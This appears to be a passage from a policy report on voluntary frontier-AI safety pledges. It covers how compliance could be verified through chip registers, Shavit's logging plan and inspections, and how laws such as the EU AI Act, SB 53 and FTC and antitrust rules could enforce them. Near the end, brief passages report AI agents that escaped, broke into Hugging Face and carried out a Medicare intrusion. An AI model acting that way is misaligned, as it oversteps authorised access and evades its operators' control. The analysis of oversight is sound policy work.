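Selection doesn't prove that a treaty has no effect, because a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and still change their behavior. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) makes this argument about countries that promise the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad. The paper was a reply to another researcher, who had argued that the promise mainly separated governments that would have complied anyway from those that would not.

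The bias can also make a programme look worse than it is, if those with something to hide are the ones who join. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that some governments may ratify a human rights treaty they don't intend to keep, in order to enter an organisation or avoid criticism. This could be why the review linked that convention to worse human rights practices and more child labour, since it seems unlikely that promising to protect children made governments treat them worse. The dirtier companies in Responsible Care had a similar reason to sign up.

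Both kinds of signatory probably exist in AI. Three companies already had frontier safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so their good records are weak evidence about the effect of signing. The six signatories that still had none at the end of 2025 may have wanted the prestige of joining, or may have meant to keep the promise and then lost interest. A simple comparison of signatories with other companies would group all of these cases together.

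### How AI compares

Frontier AI resembles each of these cases in some respects, but its least convenient features come from the biological weapons case.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few large producers, many users | Any state with good laboratories | A handful of developers, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility of a breach | High, though sometimes years late | Very low | Mixed |
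| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Nuclear weapons, for some states | No safer method with the same capabilities |
| Military value | Low | Disputed | High |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow at first, faster with genetic engineering | Very fast |

The most encouraging feature of the AI industry is its small number of developers. The chief executives of the leading companies could fit in one room, as INPO's members could, and the treaty review suggests that negotiations with fewer parties do better. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of actors grows well beyond the companies taking part in negotiations, which could not happen with a nuclear power station.

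Some breaches, such as a missing document, are easy to see. Others are hard to detect because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its owner is serving customers or training a forbidden model, just as a weapons laboratory can look like one making vaccines. Forbidden training leaves no trace that outsiders can measure, as they can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, so other parties would need some kind of access. AI companies' worries about trade secrets are very similar to the drug companies' objections to visits in 2001.

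The Montreal Protocol's bargain depended on substitutes for CFCs, which is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs. An older or narrower AI model may also be good enough for many business tasks, but it won't satisfy a company or government that wants the most capable one. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a training method that produced equally capable models and kept them under control, which is an unsolved research problem. A fund could pay for that research and share the results, and could give poorer countries the computing power and expertise they have been asking for.

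Restraint is even harder when a technology has military value. The United States gave up biological weapons when it thought it could do without them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it can do without AI, and both countries have civilian industries ready to build faster models for their militaries. Governments would give up much less by making a promise that covers only accidents, or one narrow use such as launching nuclear weapons.

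AI changes so quickly that an agreement on it would also have to be updated faster than any of these were. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals already on its list, and the change binds every member without another round of ratification. In 1987 they planned only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to update capability thresholds, though governments would have to accept being outvoted, and a yearly meeting might still be too slow.

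Periodic inspections have the same difficulty. A nuclear plant changes little between visits, but an AI company may have replaced its best model by the time an inspector returns, so METR's arrangement at Anthropic, in which evaluators stay inside the company, suits AI better. The White House Accord adds outside audits and reports to company boards, which gives its signatories a version of INPO's inspections without the rest of the system. The companies have no common grading scale, and their chief executives don't have to see themselves ranked below their rivals. The companies also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, and no American regulator has the general power to shut down a model because a private inspector warned about it.

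The nuclear operators' insurance pool might be worth copying. If every frontier developer had to help pay for the damage after a large accident, each would want to know how carefully the others worked, and an insurer could charge the careless ones more. But insurers would struggle to set premiums, since AI has only a short history of accidents and the worst possible ones could cost more than any pool could pay.

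AI also lacks the kind of public records that researchers used to expose Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because every sizeable factory had to report, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There are too few frontier developers to support the same statistics, even with complete records. But if every developer had to report serious incidents, whether or not it had signed a commitment, outsiders could at least see whether a company's record improved after it signed one.

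## Whether compliance can be checked

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program after agreeing to a ban on such weapons. How easily a company or state could hide a broken AI commitment depends on what an outsider would need to see to detect it.

Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, but the framework is the company's own account of itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

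Outsiders need access to a developer to check whether it kept a promise to test a model before release. According to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, CAISI, the American testing body, says it has carried out about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. American officials didn't say which models, so the public can't use the figure to check any particular company. Testers also have to know that they have the right model, because a developer could hand over a weaker one. According to *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, an American research non-profit, simple tools for catching this will probably be available soon, but today's chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from fooling the testers.

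Checking a company's promise to protect a model's weights requires inspecting the company's systems and habits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that whistleblowers and interviews could reveal whether most staff work under the promised security rules. But a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief, and every inspector with access is one more person the thief could bribe or hack. A confidential inspection with a short published verdict would probably be safer than full disclosure.

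A limit or pause on training is the hardest of these promises to verify. An inspector has to know how much computing power a developer has and what the developer did with all of it.

### Shavit's plan

Much of the work on that problem builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. He wanted inspectors to be able to detect a forbidden training run after it had ended, without seeing the developer's data or code. His design has three parts:

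1. At random moments, each AI chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, along with a short digital fingerprint of them. The developer keeps the copy, and the inspector can read the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data and settings. The two sides then check, without repeating the whole run, that this record would have produced the weights with that fingerprint.
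3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Chips would have to save copies of the model weights at random moments, because otherwise a developer could load a compliant model just before each save. Inspectors would also physically examine some chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site, to confirm their serial numbers and look for tampering. Shavit presented this as an outline with open problems, several of which remain unsolved.

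### Why 300 chips might be enough

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose that 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one incriminating chip is about 95%. One is enough, because the developer must then produce a record that matches the chip's fingerprint.

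| Share of chips with evidence | Chance of a find with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share that hold evidence of a training run, whether the developer owns 100,000 chips or a million. But a run on 1,000 chips involves 1% of a stock of 100,000 and only 0.1% of a stock of a million, so detecting the same run takes more inspections when the developer owns more chips.

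Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide to catch a forbidden training run. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a run of about 10^25 operations. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people if each examined 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

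### What breaks the estimate

The calculation assumes that inspectors sample from all the chips. If half of the incriminating chips are missing from the register, their share of the sample falls to about 0.5% and the chance of finding one falls to 78%. If all of them are missing, the chance is zero, however many chips the inspectors examine.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden chips the weakest point of any such agreement. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but located only 15%, partly because it looked only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

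Satellites can find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size in its test and none below it. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

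That leaves a lot of room for cheating. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, though in practice it would take somewhat longer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk.

Tampering is another problem. If a developer could erase the evidence from nine in ten chips without leaving a trace, the chance of detection would drop from 95% to 26%. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but he argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would see. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise argues that chips should reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because making them tamper-proof is unrealistic. Neither answer helps much if a government persuades the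 chip's manufacturer to build in a secret way to switch off the logging.

Compliance also becomes harder to check as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power, because the training runs that must be forbidden get smaller and use fewer chips. Shavit calculated that inspectors checking an owner of 100,000 H100s would need only 60 samples a year to catch a run of about 10^26 operations. They would need 771 for a run about a thirteenth of that size, and about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3's, from 2020. An agreement that keeps the same limit for years will therefore permit increasingly dangerous models, but lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce.

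According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a developer might also do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large training run on monitored chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the monitored run, but they would have no run to inspect if the developer also did the training in secret.

### Six kinds of check

Chip records are one of several ways to check compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten methods, with precedents and likely ways of evading each. Baker and colleagues later proposed six layers of verification that could each eventually work alone. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines their assessments with recent events.

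| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing or diverted chips | How much computing power each party has, and where | Only in parts; a full register is a near-term project |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared chips, tampering, weak security | Site layout, defences, trade secrets | The skills exist, but the host must agree |
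| Power monitoring | Large hidden sites, heavier use than declared | When and how hard a site is working | Yes for rough estimates; unproven for catching forbidden runs |
| Records kept by chips | What the chips computed | Weights and training methods, if the system leaks | No, it needs more research |
| Outside evaluators on site | Skipped tests, ignored safety rules | Unreleased models, internal disputes | Just beginning, by voluntary arrangement |
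| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records | Whatever the employee passes on | Yes in other industries |

A register is more useful if someone can confirm where the chips are. A server at a known location can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, far less than the price of the chips.

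The United States doesn't yet require chip tracking, even to enforce its own export controls. Senators were still considering it in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The article also describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024, and its agents later checked sites with Singapore's police. So inspectors can already visit a foreign data centre when the host government helps, but the case was still open more than two years after it began.

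Arms control offers more regular precedents. Wasil and colleagues point to the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia each to make 18 on-site inspections a year, and to the chemical weapons treaty, which lets members request inspections at short notice. Working out what a chip was used for last month is harder than counting missiles, but counting chips is a comparable task.

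Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site has done. It doesn't show whether the computers were training a model or simulating the climate, and an owner might disguise the demand by building next to a power plant. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

Evaluators working inside a company, as METR may at Anthropic, can learn much more, but a rival state would have to trust their findings. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but its rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a developer. Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's findings, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept METR's.

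Whistleblowers can report violations without any new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' cash received $83 million. The main weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that a government can choose loyal staff and keep the project small. It could also stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews. If inspectors interview everyone, a person who talks to them doesn't stand out.

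### Checking without revealing secrets

Each side wants to inspect the other's work closely while revealing little of its own. Several proposals try to solve this by limiting what information leaves the site. Shavit's fingerprints, for instance, cannot be used to copy the model. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard, where a program could check the developer's records and report only whether they comply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

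A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nuclear inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the missile bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement for recognising a harmful system in advance.

This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities, because experts would disagree about the test results. It is weaker against a limit on computing power, which inspectors can at least count. But Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed below a numerical limit doesn't prove that the limit makes anyone safer.

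Verification can also give one party too much power. If chips stop working without a regularly renewed licence, whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such shutdown, but many states might still refuse to buy the chips.

### One year or eight?

Estimates of how long it would take to set up verification vary widely. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, which they think the United States could introduce in about a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Ansari cites a timetable of five and a half to eight years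 for chips that measure their own use: 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years before enough are in service.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Export checks can rely on sellers who must obey American law, special equipment can be added to existing data centres, and new chips have to replace old ones. But Ansari's timetable is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to wait for the ideal system. That system relies on advanced chips being made by a small number of companies, and he warns that production may spread to more companies in about the same period.

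It is also not clear that serious work on verification has begun. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Engineers could start work on these measures before the two governments agree on any limit.

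Researchers also disagree about whether partial checks would be good enough in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments allow enough access. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon, but expect that states could get round the chip-based methods until research advances. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because if nobody can find hidden sites, inspectors see only the computing power each party chooses to show.

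Combining weak checks helps, but less than it would if the checks were independent. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time. But a state that puts a data centre underground will probably also falsify the electricity records and pick its staff carefully, so the methods would tend to fail together.

Whether partial checks are enough depends heavily on the size of the training runs an agreement covers. An agreement that covered only runs on several hundred thousand chips could reasonably start with a register, satellites, inspections and whistleblowers, because a project of that size is hard to hide and employs many people. Inspectors using the same tools would probably miss a secret run on 1,000 chips.

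## How law can back a voluntary promise

Inspectors who find that a company has broken its promise can do little unless some law attaches a consequence. Governments can attach one without a new treaty. They can accept a voluntary code as a way of complying with a statute, make companies follow their own policies, require outside audits, or punish a false promise as deception. Competition law can hinder voluntary promises, because it may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

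### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the code of practice fills in the details. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

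Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's AI code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories plus xAI.

| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

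A signatory can follow the code to show that it obeys the Act. A company that hasn't signed has to persuade the Commission in some other way, which means more paperwork and less certainty about the result. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Act, the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

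Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, but it must still obey the Act. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The code puts some pressure on them, but Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show that they had a choice.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

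The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two years later it hadn't published a full one, and nobody could make it do so. But Mistral has also signed the EU code. If its models are advanced enough for the code's safety chapter to apply, the Commission can ask to see its framework and penalise it under the Act if it has no adequate way of managing the risks. The public may still not see the whole document, because the code lets companies publish a summary.

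### Holding companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Developers must review the framework every year, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reason within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

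California's SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher penalty for repeat offenders.

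| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same group |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

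SB 53 would have covered some of the failures described earlier. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, it broke its own draft framework and faced only criticism. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A large developer that ignores its own framework can also be fined, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

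California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause. The law was already in force in February 2026, but it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change, which Anthropic did. California can still punish a company for secretly breaking its promise.

The law may encourage companies to make vague commitments. A company can be penalized for breaking a specific promise, such as "we will halt training if a model passes this test", but probably not for writing "we may consider additional measures". SaferAI's low scores suggest that companies already preferred vague wording when they had no legal reason to.

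The $1 million penalty is also small for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in that much every 26 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine because it could bring internal documents into court.

SB 53 also doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its framework. Initial proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, but the final law was narrower, according to the law firm Steptoe. One draft would have delayed audits until 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow.

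Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. That may leave enough time to find auditors while still being early enough for the audits to matter, but a shortage of auditors is a real concern. METR has only six people inside Anthropic, and several companies will need comparable teams at once. The record of ISO 14001 suggests that audits help only some of the time. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will also correctly report that it complies, even if the framework is weak.

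### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer law already covers some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and its 1983 policy statement sets out a three-part test for deception. First, a company's claim or omission must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably. Third, the claim or omission must be material, which means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

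Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and a customer chooses its chatbot for that reason. If no expert ever tested the latest model, the FTC would have a strong case. Its case would be weak against a company that said only that it "takes safety seriously", because nobody could show that the claim was false.

Most safety pledges fall in between. A company that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and then didn't has clearly broken its word, but it could argue that its customers never heard of the promise. A company that changes its policy openly also has a good defence, at least for what it does afterwards.

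The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. This process is slow, but $5 billion is far more than any voluntary pledge has cost an AI company.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to a source quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency is looking at unfair as well as deceptive practices, probably including harm from rogue AI systems. A practice can be unfair even if the company never promised anything, so the inquiry may have little to do with pledges. The same source said the inquiry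 had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

In mid-October, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and privacy content, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, since investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what it might do (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and no outcome was public by early December. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws.

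A company can avoid the risk of liability under deception law by promising nothing. If the FTC punished only broken safety pledges, lawyers would advise their clients to make fewer pledges. A law like SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they follow it.

### When a promise to slow down may be illegal

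Companies that make stronger promises to each other can run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including those in which competitors fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification.

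A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, argues Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

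| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share technical details of threats and flaws | Little, if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | High |
| A statute orders all of them to pause | Mostly disappears |

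Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that relied on this argument and lost would have to pay three times the damages.

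The theory of repeated games suggests that a pause holds best when the parties commit themselves, check on each other and penalise cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove an agreement existed. The pause that carries the least legal risk for companies may therefore be the least likely to last.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his September essay, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They argue that antitrust law does not let rivals decide privately that competing is too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

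The subscribers are right that the law gives rivals no such general permission, but they will have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything. The pauses that followed had different lengths and reasons, and Meta, which the subscribers didn't sue, also delayed a model.

### Exemptions that companies have asked for

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies later asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence.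 That is true of evaluators and audits, which each company can arrange alone.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep out newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks and describes a possible model. In 2014, the two agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

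A similar statement about AI would help companies share information about jailbreaks and incidents, which they already do through the Frontier Model Forum. It would be less useful for a slowdown, which directly affects output and release dates. Such statements also don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court may find them persuasive.

Another existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives registered research ventures protection that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as only partial.

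Almost none of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request a ruse.

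In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Loupia (2026) cites the case as a warning to AI companies. The carmakers' engineers could legitimately discuss some technical standards, but they also used their meetings to make sure nobody went beyond the legal minimum. AI companies could do the same by agreeing on a modest set of safety tests and then treating it as a ceiling.

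A broad exemption therefore seems hard to justify, and guidance would probably be too weak to protect a real slowdown. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Mandatory restraint would be legally simpler than voluntary restraint, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. But Felstead doubts that Congress will pass such a statute soon.

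### Should pledges become law now?

Some people think voluntary codes should come first, because legislators need to see what works before they require it. SB 53 supports this view. Legislators could require companies to write frontier safety frameworks because a dozen companies had already written them. Anthropic backed the bill, while several trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. The EU code was also useful as a draft, since outside experts, companies and civil society groups worked out details that the AI Act had left open.

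But a law based on a voluntary promise can also copy its weaknesses. Three of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison had no capability thresholds, and a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks doesn't add them. By June 2026, Amodei had gone beyond transparency and called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing and for government power to block models that fail, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In his November essay, he also opposed broad federal preemption, in which a national law would override the states' AI laws, according to thezvi. If that national law were weak, the public could have less protection than California gives it now.

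AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks governments are wasting time on new promises. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to the Call for Control by saying that a worldwide accord would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch).

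He is right about the time. The Council of Europe's convention has been open for signature for more than two years, whereas the FTC sent its subpoenas about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Negotiating treaties and enforcing laws also require different people, so a government can't reasonably use one as an excuse for neglecting the other.

His confidence in existing law seems less justified. Hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a company that ignored repeated warnings that its agents escape. Australia's data breach rules did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. The Commission had been able to fine developers for only seven weeks when Spielkamp spoke, so it was too early to call the EU's enforcement a failure.

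Others worry about the opposite mistake, that governments will write rules too early and be stuck with bad ones. According to an article in Lawfare, many bills treat AI as static, and their definitions may not fit future models. The thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act are open to this objection. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside SB 53. To address this, California will have a state agency recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. That's sensible, but legislators still have to adopt the changes.

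The other fear is that rules will burden small companies and protect large ones. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for its generic rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Anthropic's position as a leader that wants to slow the race, but concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

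The state laws are a poor example of this danger because their main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and writing and following a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Mandatory testing before release could do more harm to competition, especially if developers of open models had to show that nobody could remove their safeguards. But the exemption for smaller companies means that a start-up with a very capable model and few customers would escape the main duties, even though an accident there could be just as serious.

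### Where national law stops

A government can regulate foreign companies that want its customers. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so Meta can't avoid it by refusing to sign the code. But a company can keep a model out of Europe, and the Commission can't do much about how the company trains that model in Texas or Hangzhou. It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which is the kind the July attack started with.

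California can reach only companies that have some connection with the state. The largest American developers do, but a Chinese company that publishes its model weights and sells nothing in California might not. Even if a court ruled against such a company, the state could struggle to collect the fine, and a court order would not bring back copies already downloaded.

The same limit applies to permission. If Congress let American companies agree to slow down, the European Commission could still object to an agreement that affected European customers. Chinese developers would have no duty to join, and an American company that lost ground to them would have reason to ask Congress to end the slowdown.
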